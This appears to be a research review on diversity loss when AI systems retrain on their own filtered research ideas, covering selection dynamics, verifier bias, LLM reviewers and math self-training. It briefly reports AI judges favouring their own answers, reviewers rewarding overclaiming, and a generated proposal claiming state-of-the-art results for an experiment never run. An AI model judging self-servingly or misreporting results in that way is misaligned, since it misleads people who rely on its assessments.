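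*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a paper about the risks to low-resource communities, mentions the argument that some loss is useful because retraining might clear out invalid information, which is less grounded in the world. For research ideas, this would require rare directions to be wrong more often than common ones. Without a filter, retraining removes directions because they are rare, whether or not they are any good.

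### Selection

Suppose method family *k* has a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the generator's ideas, and the filter accepts a fraction *a<sub>k</sub>* of them. Retraining on the accepted ideas gives

new *p<sub>k</sub>* = *p<sub>k</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>* / *ā*,

where *ā* is the acceptance rate across all families. A family grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. Small differences in acceptance compound because each round starts from the shares left by the last one.

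If three families start with equal shares and are accepted at constant rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, their shares after ten rounds are proportional to 0.6<sup>10</sup>, 0.5<sup>10</sup> and 0.4<sup>10</sup>.

| Rounds | 60% family | 50% family | 40% family | Effective number of families | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.00 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 2.92 | 51.3% |
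| 5 | 65.2% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 2.00 | 55.7% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 1.35 | 58.3% |
| 20 | 97.4% | 2.5% | 0.03% | 1.05 | 59.7% |

A family whose ideas succeed 40% of the time is still worth exploring, yet it has almost vanished by round ten, while overall acceptance has risen by about 8 percentage points. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady progress, and definitions of collapse based on performance would not count this as collapse.

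Selection is faster than sampling loss, and a larger batch doesn't slow it. Light fine-tuning also slows selection less than it slows sampling loss. If the generator moves a tenth of the way towards each batch, selection becomes about 10 times slower, while sampling loss becomes 100 times slower.

The two mechanisms can also combine to remove a direction that the filter prefers. Suppose a new direction makes up 0.1% of the generator's ideas and has a 60% acceptance rate, while the rest have a 50% rate. A training batch of 1,000 accepted ideas will contain 1.2 ideas from the new direction on average. Its share should grow by about 20% a round, but it starts with so few copies that it can easily disappear by chance. If each copy is modeled as the start of its own random family tree, the direction dies out about 69% of the time. Even an accurate filter can't bring it back, because the filter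 only selects from ideas the generator proposes.

### When selection stops

The constant acceptance rates in this example are a strong assumption, because they mean the generator learns which families do well but never which ideas within a family will pass. Suppose instead that the filter is a perfect yes/no checker, so each idea either always passes or always fails, and that retraining reproduces the accepted ideas in exactly the proportions in which they passed. After one round the generator proposes only ideas that pass, so every family has an acceptance rate of 100% and the shares stay at 40%, 33.3% and 26.7%. The effective number of families falls from 3 to 2.92 and then stays constant.

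Research falls somewhere between these cases. A generator can learn to avoid code that crashes, which brings the acceptance rates of different families closer together. But new ideas always carry some risk of failure, and that risk still differs between families. A filter that seems to be a yes/no test may also be relative. If an idea must beat the best recipe so far, the standard rises every round, and a family that passed easily at first can start to fail.

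Reinforcement learning weakens the result in another way, because an early lead among equally correct answers feeds on itself, as d'Aliberti and colleagues described.

With graded or relative scores, selection continues until only the top-scoring ideas remain, even if every score is accurate. If the filter keeps the better half of each batch, it rejects half the ideas in every round, however good they are. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out the general case. Its motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offer several pictures for a prompt and let the user choose one.

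In their model, the generator produces *K* candidates and a user picks one with probability proportional to *e<sup>r</sup>*, where *r* is the candidate's reward. The next generator trains on the picks. When *K* is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by *e<sup>r</sup>* divided by the average *e<sup>r</sup>*, which is the selection formula with *e<sup>r</sup>* in place of the acceptance rate. An output's probability can grow by at most a factor of *K* in one round, so choosing between two candidates narrows the generator more slowly than choosing among ten.

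Suppose three families start with equal shares and have accurate scores of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. With large *K*, the ratio of the top family's share to the second's grows by a factor of *e*<sup>0.1</sup> each round, an increase of about 10%. After ten rounds the shares are roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. After fifty, the top family has more than 99%.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward, measured as *e<sup>r</sup>*, rises in every round by at least a fixed multiple of the reward's variance and eventually approaches the highest value that the first generator could reach. The variance therefore shrinks to zero. Filtering raises the average by selecting among candidates that differ in reward, and the same selection reduces those differences. They also proved that if the first generator gives some probability to the best possible outputs, the loop converges to the first generator's distribution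 restricted to those outputs, with their relative proportions intact. If the reward is 1 for a correct idea and 0 for a wrong one, all correct ideas tie for the top and their variety survives, but if the reward has many grades, very few ideas may tie.

The same proof links the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chat models on people's preferences. That method balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With large *K*, *t* rounds of the loop give the same result as one run of that method with a penalty weight of 1/*t*. Each additional round therefore lets the model move further from the original.

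Another experiment tested the theory on a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were kept. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the classes became steadily more unequal in size. This rule does not favour any class by design, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Something similar could happen with a research filter that rewards clear results, since some kinds of method produce clear results more easily.

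### Preferences that change with exposure

Ferbach and colleagues assumed users' preferences never change. But a reviewer who reads mostly the system's own output may come to prefer it, and developers sometimes retrain a model reviewer on recently accepted work. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this second feedback loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, users' preferences shift slightly after each round towards the average features of the generator's current output.

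If the generator trains only on its users' picks, the generator and its users can settle on any single output, because the users' preferences shift to match whichever output the generator converges on, and then neither changes further. Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a large enough lead will take over if the users' preferences are also close enough to it and no other output has the same features. When preferences are fixed, the output with the highest reward wins, but when they change, the winner may just be the output that was ahead, so a loop's final direction could depend on where it started.

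In Wei and colleagues' experiment, also on CIFAR-10, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred aeroplanes. When users initially preferred cats, the generator ended with cats. The outcome therefore depended on initial preferences, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shifting preferences from that of fixed ones. A fixed preference for aeroplanes would also have filled the output with them, and preferences were set to shift only 1% of the way each round.

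With 90% real images as reference data in every training batch, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point instead of collapsing. The accompanying theorem guarantees that training reaches the same end point from any start if the synthetic share is small enough. Even when users barely have preferences, the theorem allows at most about one-sixth synthetic data. At the strength of preference used in the experiment, it allows less than one part in ten billion, far below the experiment's 10%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants behind this condition are worst-case values, so the simulation is better evidence than the theorem for how much reference data a developer might need.

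### Filters that make mistakes

In most fields the filter is also wrong some of the time. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a yes/no verifier with imperfect knowledge of the truth, using linear regression, where the model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of those numbers and accepts a data point if it lies within a certain distance of what that estimate predicts. Filtering removes outliers, which makes the model's estimates less variable, but it also pulls them towards the verifier's estimate.

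In the short run, the steadying effect can be strong enough to improve the model. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's central estimate, so it ends at the truth only if that estimate is exactly right. The verifier's strictness changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends.

Early gains can reverse even when the model estimates a single number. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the model's first estimate is 1. The model generates values scattered around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts those between −1.5 and 1.5, a range wrongly centered on 0, and the average of the accepted values becomes the model's next estimate. With unlimited samples, successive estimates are 1, 0.51, 0.28 and 0.15. The first round brings the model almost exactly to the true value, but each later round moves it further away, so a developer who checked only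 the first round would conclude that the loop works.

Although this verifier only accepts or rejects values, the drift doesn't stop after one round as it did with the perfect checker, because retraining can't teach the model the edges of the accepted range. Each round, the model scatters new values around its latest estimate. Some always fall outside the range, mostly on the side away from the verifier, and discarding them moves the average again. Language models probably behave a little like this too, since fine-tuning on accepted ideas also raises the probability of similar ideas that would fail.

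Yi and colleagues found that filtering also helped in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. They judged that its digits looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 pictures, while an unfiltered loop produced badly degraded ones. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a good enough verifier likewise turned a loss into a gain on arithmetic tasks. These results concern quality, but a loop can improve its average output for many rounds while converging on whatever the verifier rates as typical.

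The type of error matters more than the number of errors. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers what happens when a fraction of the picks follow a false reward instead of the true one, as they might if a competitor paid people to choose badly. If the false reward tends to be high where the true one is high, the true reward still converges to its maximum. Errors unrelated to the true reward only slow convergence. If the false reward tends to be low where the true one is high, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

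Research filters can make the damaging kind of error, a consistent bias against one direction, without anyone intending it. The recommender-system filter that Zou and colleagues describe, which favours quick gains from the loss formula, could be an example. Verifier fidelity does not reveal this bias, because two filters can both get one pair in six wrong, one at random and the other always against the slower direction.

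### What reference data can hold in place

If reference data make up a fraction *w* of every training batch, no family's share can fall below *w* times its share of the reference data, apart from sampling noise. The shares settle where the filter's pull balances the reference data's:

*p<sub>k</sub>* = *w* × (reference share of *k*) / (1 − (1 − *w*) *a<sub>k</sub>* / *ā*),

with *ā* as the average acceptance rate at the settled shares. Wei and colleagues derive an equation of the same form for users who choose among many candidates. The table applies it to the three families with acceptance rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, with equal shares in the reference data. It also includes the scheme of keeping all earlier batches.

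| Training data in each round | 60% family | 50% family | 40% family | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly accepted ideas only, after ten rounds | 85% | 14% | 1.5% | 1.35 |
| All earlier batches plus the new one, after ten rounds | 47% | 32% | 21% | 2.7 |
| 10% reference data, settled shares | 74% | 16% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 50% reference data, settled shares | 40% | 33% | 27% | 2.9 |

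Keeping the old batches works well over ten rounds, but it only delays selection, because the original data become a smaller part of the pool every round and the top family keeps gaining. Adding reference data at a constant fraction stops this shift. Even 10% keeps the weakest family at 9%, although the generator still ends up much narrower than it began.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop with reference data still ends up with a higher average reward than it started with, but no longer reaches the maximum. They also prove a limit on how far the generator can drift from the reference data, which applies only when synthetic data make up less than 1/*K* of the batch. A loop that keeps the best of ten candidates would therefore need more than 90% reference data. The floor under each family has no such condition, and it is the more useful guarantee for rare directions.

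The floor can still be very low. With 20% reference data, a direction that makes up 0.1% of the human papers is guaranteed only 0.02% of the generator's ideas. At that share, a batch of 1,000 proposals would include it about 18% of the time. Developers may therefore gain more from choosing reference data carefully than from adding more of it. Wei and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, aiming to keep each of four threatened classes above 8% of the output. With equal numbers of real images from every class and 50% synthetic data, all four ended below 8%. When they weighted the reference data towards the threatened classes, all four stayed above 8% with 67% synthetic data, at about 7% higher cost. The method requires developers to know in advance which classes to protect, which is much harder for research ideas than for CIFAR-10's ten image classes.

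Even plentiful reference data may not preserve fine detail. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies image generators that work by removing noise step by step. For numerical reasons, developers stop this process slightly early, which leaves a little blur in the output. With a fixed share of fresh real data in each round, the generator settles on one distribution, but that distribution always differs from the real data. Fine features, such as the tails and separate peaks, fade more than coarse ones. The cause is specific to this type of model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models, but it shows that small, systematic errors in retraining can accumulate in the tail even without sampling errors or a filter.

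Reference data also protect only the directions they contain. If a loop discovers an approach that no human paper has tried, the reference data guarantee it no minimum share of the training data. The approach starts from a handful of ideas, and its survival depends on its acceptance rate. The calculation for a rare but better direction suggests that the new approach will often disappear.

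## What experiments, reviewers and citation scores accept

A model trained on its own accepted ideas loses diversity faster when the filter's acceptance rates differ more between method families. Those differences depend partly on how good the ideas are and partly on what the filter can detect, which varies between experiments, reviewers and citation scores.

### Experiments

An idea passes an experiment only if a model can turn it into working code and the code improves the chosen metric. The acceptance rate for a type of idea is the product of those two probabilities. Suppose that small optimizer changes run correctly 90% of the time and beat the baseline in 10% of those runs, while new architectures run correctly 40% of the time and beat it in 15%. The experiments then accept 9% of the optimizer ideas and 6% of the architecture ideas, even though architecture ideas that run are more likely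 to beat the baseline. If the model starts by proposing equal numbers of each, and each round of retraining makes its proposals match the mix of accepted ideas, optimizer changes make up about 88% of its proposals after five rounds.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the chance that an idea produces a valid result can vary a great deal. When Si and colleagues changed the model that wrote the code, the share of one generator's ideas that did so fell by half.

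In a 25-minute speedrun test, a method that helps only in long runs or large models scores the same as a method that never helps. Ideas that need new data, new hardware or a new way of measuring success don't get scored at all.

### Model reviewers

Model reviewers are much cheaper than experiments, and some research systems already depend on them. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the AI Scientist uses an automated reviewer to decide which of its own papers to keep, and a system called CycleResearcher trains its generator on the scores of a paired reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes the AI Scientist's reviewer, which is built from OpenAI's o4-mini model. It writes five reviews of each paper, and a model acting as area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions, merges them. Using five reviews from one model averages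 out random errors, but any preference the model has will appear in all five.

LLM reviewers can separate weak papers from acceptable ones, but they are poor at recognising the best. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none reproduced the human distinction between papers accepted as posters and papers chosen for talks. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, review ICLR papers. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7 out of 10, whatever human reviewers thought.

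Model reviewers also tend to be generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. This generosity narrows the range of ideas in a training loop when reviewers are more generous to some families of ideas than to others, since a filter that accepted everything would leave each family's share unchanged.

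The best-documented form of unevenness is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. If a filter kept the top four of eight, a shift of that size would admit a typical fifth-placed answer. The preference appeared both with and without a scoring rubric.

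*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies of self-preference confused bias with quality, because a strong model is right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. The comparison by Ansari and colleagues avoids this problem by holding the answer fixed. It can't show whether a judge favors its own style or its own mistaken beliefs, but either would do the same harm in a training loop. But in a comparison of judges on general questions in *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers.

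The evidence on research papers is weaker. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers accepted 78% of model-written papers and 49% of human-written ones, a gap that could reflect either favouritism or quality. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from real conferences, where model-assisted reviews seemed to give model-assisted papers an extra 0.376 points. When the researchers compared different reviews of the same paper, the extra fell to 0.096 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Their explanation is that model-assisted reviews are lenient towards all weak papers, and model-assisted papers are more often weak. But people wrote these papers and reviews with models' help, so the result doesn't rule out self-preference in a fully automatic loop.

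When every proposal comes from one generator, a reviewer's preference for that generator's work would not favour one family of ideas over another, but a preference for predictable text would. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wataoka and colleagues, in which model judges rated low-perplexity text, which a model can easily predict, higher than human evaluators did. If the same holds for research ideas, a model reviewer would give lower scores to the generator's more unusual ideas. The audits cited in *Autonomous Research Agents* also found a bias about content, since model reviewers penalised statements that disclosed risks and rewarded confident overclaiming.

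A panel of AI reviewers from several companies provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, had Gemini and Claude score papers produced by automated research systems, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.907. They take this as a sign of reliability, but two judges with the same bias would agree just as closely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did.

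### What repeated review can repair

Some loops use a reviewer to improve an idea as well as to judge it. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise 25 rejected and 5 borderline-accepted ICLR papers five times each. In every round, the system changed the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the paper. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions then assessed the result.

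The revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unsupported claims, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, meaning a lack of novelty or significance. Part of this gap arose because Vats and colleagues told the system to keep each paper's central contribution fixed. The result shows that improving the rest of a paper did little to change the reviewer's opinion of its idea, but it therefore doesn't measure how well AI can improve ideas in general.

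The average score still rose, from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best version. All 30 papers scored at least 6 at their best, compared with 12 at the start. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates this gain somewhat, but the average from a reviewer that took no part in the revisions also rose, from 5.50 to 6.15. A filter that accepted any paper scoring 6 or more would have accepted all 30, although the reviewer still objected to many of the ideas. A generator retrained on those papers would learn to produce ideas whose scores improve with extra experiments, whether or not the ideas are new.

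### Rewards learned from citations and taste

Developers can also train a reward model on human judgements of past research, such as citations. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sampled 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a model extract each paper's research goal and idea. They divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five classes, from almost no citations to 40 or more a year. They then trained a reward model to predict the class from the goal and the idea.

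The reward for a new idea is its predicted class, numbered 0 to 4, multiplied by 1.25, so it ranges from 0 to 5. The generator trains on this reward with GRPO, in groups of four ideas per goal. The reward model predicted the right class 48% of the time and came within one class 90.6% of the time. GPT-5 without special training predicted the right class 27.7% of the time.

Much of that success may come from knowing which topics attract citations. Kale and colleagues also tested simple word-based models. One given only the goal reached a rank correlation of 0.506 with the true classes, and adding the idea raised it only to 0.547. All four ideas in a training group share a goal, so the generator can learn only from the part of the score that depends on the idea. If the full reward model behaves similarly, that part is small and could easily reflect which techniques were in fashion. Kale and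 colleagues say that citations may reflect popularity and dominant paradigms, and that their method encourages ideas likely "to resemble historically impactful scientific directions".

Three GPT models compared the generator's ideas with the original human ones, and by majority vote they judged 51.7% of the trained generator's ideas impactful, up from 30.7% before training. The individual models' figures for the trained generator ranged from 19.9% to 81.8%. In one winning example, about detecting fake faces, the generated proposal claimed "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had run the experiment.

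Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced the crowd with one researcher at a time. Two PhD students and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and each set of ratings trained its own reward model. The full reward is

*R* = taste score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty.

A separate model, the quality judge, scores faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and can subtract up to one point for each. The penalties can therefore total five points, more than the four-point range of the students' ratings, which ran from −2 to 2. The quality judge also mattered more than the taste score in an ablation where one of the language models acted as the researcher. That model preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version that lacked the quality judge, but in only 51 of 76 with a version that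 lacked the taste score.

The novelty penalty does not protect variety, because it compares each idea with the supplied literature but not with the generator's other ideas. Eight versions of one new approach could all avoid the penalty. Gu and colleagues also set to zero both the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the bonus for varied output. Neither they nor Kale and colleagues measured variety, since both evaluated a single idea per request.

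The reward models show how much the choice of researcher matters. The one trained on Claude Haiku's ratings ordered pairs of ideas as Gemini would 91% of the time. It matched the two students' orderings 54% and 46% of the time, and guessing would match about 50%. The models trained on human ratings were given less of the literature, which may explain some of the difference, but a filter based on a model's taste still seems to be a poor substitute for human taste.

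A third design, *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), directly rewards agreement with published work. It gives the generator a problem that a recent human paper addressed. The main reward gives equal weight to a judge's opinion of the proposal, the proposal's agreement with the paper's solution, and the overlap between the two reference lists. The system searches other fields for solutions to similar problems, which may widen what it proposes, but a sound approach still loses reward if the human authors did not take it.

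### Human reviewers

Human judgement would not remove the bias against unusual ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

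Early citation counts show a similar bias. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied research articles published in 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be highly cited in the first few years. A reward based on early citations would therefore penalise some of the papers that are most cited later.

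### Directions without a quick signal

Conceptual work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is hard for all of these filters to judge. A typical project might ask what it would mean for a model to deceive its user. An experiment cannot score this work because there is no metric to improve. A proof checker is useful only after someone has chosen the definitions, which is often the difficult part. A model reviewer can read the argument but has no result to check it against. The weaknesses of such a paper are mostly in the idea itself, and repeated review rarely resolved weaknesses of that kind.

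Citation rewards depend on the size of a paper's audience. Under the scheme used by Kale and colleagues, a paper needs at least 15 citations a year to reach the second-highest class, which is difficult in a small field. Liu and colleagues trained their generator only on papers that propose a new method, excluding position papers, surveys and benchmarks, so it never gets a conceptual paper as a training target.

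Ideas that take many years to prove useful can be judged too early. A 2021 paper with one citation a year by 2026 would be labeled low-impact in Kale and colleagues' training data, even if the field adopted its idea in 2030. An experiment would show only that the idea failed to beat the baseline.

A researcher's taste is the only signal here that could favour such work early, if the researcher values it. Gu and colleagues also instructed their quality judge not to mark work down for being ambitious, expensive or theoretical. This is a sensible precaution, though the model may not follow the instruction.

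### Weak ideas and weak families

A filter is meant to reject ideas, so less variety among the accepted ideas may just mean that it works. *AppliedScientist* offers some support for this. Vats and colleagues checked the 17 objections that remained after the last round, and 14 named earlier work. All 23 papers cited in those objections existed and supported the reviewer's point. On this evidence, the reviewer was right to keep objecting to most of those ideas.

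A correct verdict on one idea doesn't establish the value of its whole family, but retraining on accepted ideas makes a model more likely to propose anything that resembles them. Suppose half of a generator's proposals come from a safe family, in which 50% of ideas pass and each success is worth 1 unit. The other half come from a risky family, in which 10% pass and each success is worth 5. A proposal from either family is worth 0.5 units on average. Even if a yes/no filter judges every idea correctly, three rounds of exact retraining reduce the risky family's share from 50% to 0.8%.

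Dropping a whole family of ideas makes sense when they fail for a shared reason that more time, a better implementation or a larger test would not remove. Experiment scores, citation classes and taste ratings do not include that reason. A written review often does, but a loop that trains only on the review's score discards it.

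## Training experiments on problems with checkable answers

Researchers can run a self-training loop on mathematics and coding problems with known answers, where the filter is almost perfect, and then switch to a weaker filter. This separates the harm done by the filter's mistakes from the harm done by retraining itself. Several groups have run such loops for a few rounds and tracked variety. The models mostly answered questions people had set, so the experiments are good evidence about the range of solutions a retrained model can find, but weaker evidence about what it would choose to work on.

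### Pass@k

Most of these studies measure variety with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its pass@*k* on that problem is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

and its score on a test is the average over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When *k* is large, pass@*k* mostly reflects how many problems the model can solve at all.

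Suppose one model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, while another solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 30%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first model almost certainly solves both, so its pass@64 is close to 100%, while the second model's is 50%. If retraining turned the first model into the second, a developer who tracked only pass@1 would see no change.

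Variety that consists only of different wrong answers does not raise pass@*k*. But pass@*k* also does not measure how many ways a model can solve a problem, so it can stay level while the number of methods shrinks.

A high pass@*k* can also come from lucky guesses, since many mathematics problems have short numerical answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by reading solutions to school word problems from the GSM8K dataset that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For the base model, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. For a model trained with reinforcement learning, 23 of 25 did. Guessing therefore explains little of the success at large *k*, at least on problems of this kind.

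### Models that grade their own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, ran the full loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote solutions, then labelled each one correct or incorrect with a short justification. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the solutions it had labelled correct.

The model was a weak judge of its own answers. Before training, it solved 53.2% of the test problems, and keeping only the answers it approved raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, so more than 40% of the approved answers were still wrong. Song and colleagues call the 4.1-point improvement the generation-verification gap. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds of training, and about as quickly in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some of the smaller models' accuracy gains in the first round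 came only from learning to write answers in the format the test expected.

Pass@*k* rose from round to round when *k* was small and fell when *k* was large. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but it solved fewer problems when given many attempts. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

They then changed only the filter. When they filtered the solutions with the true answers, pass@*k* did not fall at any *k* they tested. When they used Qwen-1.5 72B as the judge, pass@*k* fell again, although the judge was about ten times larger than the model it was judging.

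Their explanation is that an imperfect judge accepts some wrong answers, and on some questions the model concentrates on one of them. In an invented example, a model gives the right answer to a hard problem 5% of the time, one tempting wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers the rest of the time. The judge accepts the tempting answer 80% of the time, the right answer 50% of the time because it looks unusual, and the others 10% of the time. If retraining copies the mix of accepted answers exactly, the chance of a right answer rises to 6.3% after one round, then drops to 1.2% after five rounds and 0.1% after ten. Pass@64 starts at 96% and falls to 53% after five rounds and 7% after ten. If true labels replaced the judge, the tempting answer would disappear in the first round.

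Song and colleagues did not count how many questions followed this pattern, and they compared the filters using only one small model and one set of problems. But the three filters differed in the direction their explanation would predict, and later work on reinforcement learning found the same kind of concentration on wrong answers.

They also paired models of different sizes. Larger judges improved the filtered answers more, but a given judge helped less when the generator was stronger, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the same holds as one generator improves over the loop, a fixed judge will become less useful.

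A model also needs knowledge to check its answers. On trivia questions, self-filtering improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, most models still gained nothing. But Qwen-2 72B, which initially solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, gained 17 points by filtering its own answers.

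### Hard problems disappear from the training data

When a model trains on its own solutions, the training data can narrow even if every wrong answer is removed. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) filtered solutions against the known answers, so wrong reasoning could get through only if it reached the right result. The data still became unbalanced because the model solved some problems more often than others. With eight attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about seven solutions to the next training set, while one that it solves 5% of the time contributes 0.4 on average and has a 66% chance of contributing none.

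Ding and colleagues call the result tail narrowing. Compared with the original human-written data, the models' accepted solutions covered easier problems, were shorter, and used more predictable wording. The researchers ran the loop for four rounds, starting with a round of training on human solutions. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once and its average score on three mathematics tests.

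| Model | Problems solved, 8 attempts | Problems solved, up to 128 attempts on hard ones | Score after training on human solutions | Score after the loop, 8 attempts | Score after the loop with partial solutions as hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 80.7% | 21.0 | 21.5 | 25.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.6% | 88.7% | 37.3 | 36.9 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 79.8% | 92.2% | 50.0 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
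| Mistral-7B | 61.9% | 85.1% | 28.3 | 25.2 | 31.2 |

With eight attempts per problem, between a fifth and almost half of the problems had no correct solution to train on. Two of the four models ended up scoring lower than they had after training on human solutions alone. Extra attempts recovered many of the missing problems, but the gains slowed as the number of samples grew. For Llama2-7B, the larger search needed 1.67 million samples instead of 240,000.

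A further test suggests that the missing problems caused some of the stagnation. Whenever a model failed every attempt at a problem, the researchers added the human solution to its training data. Performance improved across the models and numbers of attempts they tried. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between narrow data and poor scores, although the human solutions may also have helped because they were better written than the model's own.

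Covering more problems did not always lead to a higher score. Giving Llama2-7B a full human solution as a hint raised its coverage to 99.9% of problems, but it scored only 24.3. With only the opening steps of a solution, and more added after each failure, it covered 82.0% and scored 25.9. Models that saw the whole solution tended to skip steps when they wrote their own, so the extra problems came with poorer reasoning.

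Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. They ran five rounds of self-improvement on 7,980 mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty. The original data was spread fairly evenly across the levels, but 51.1% of the solutions Qwen2-VL-7B generated were for the easiest problems and almost none were for the hardest. Over the rounds, the share of training data from problems the model always solved grew, while the share from problems it solved once in four attempts shrank.

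The solutions to hard problems also got worse, which the filter couldn't detect because it checked only the final answer. In the first round, harder problems had longer solutions. By the fifth, the hardest problems had the shortest solutions, averaging 136 tokens (words or parts of words), a reduction of 56.5%. Some accepted responses gave an answer with no reasoning.

More sampling helped only at the start. After the first round, a loop with 16 attempts per problem was 3.89 points ahead of one with four, but after the fifth it was 0.39 points behind. Changing the mix of the training data was more effective. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the accepted solutions to hard problems until every solved problem appeared equally often. Without adding any new solutions, this cut the easiest level's share of the data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%.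 The model's score on problems like those in training rose from 43.0 to 47.1.

Both groups started each round from the original pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the latest data, so earlier rounds could affect later ones only through the solutions. A loop that kept training the same weights might lose diversity faster, because the narrowing could also build up in the weights.

They also gave every problem the same basic number of attempts in each round, so the model tried hard problems again even after failing them. In a research loop, the generator would also choose the problems, so a topic with a low success rate could drop out of the training data and not be attempted again.

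### Pass@k after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses failed attempts as well as successful ones, so one might expect it to preserve more variety. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards an answer only if a program confirms that it is right. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and questions about images.

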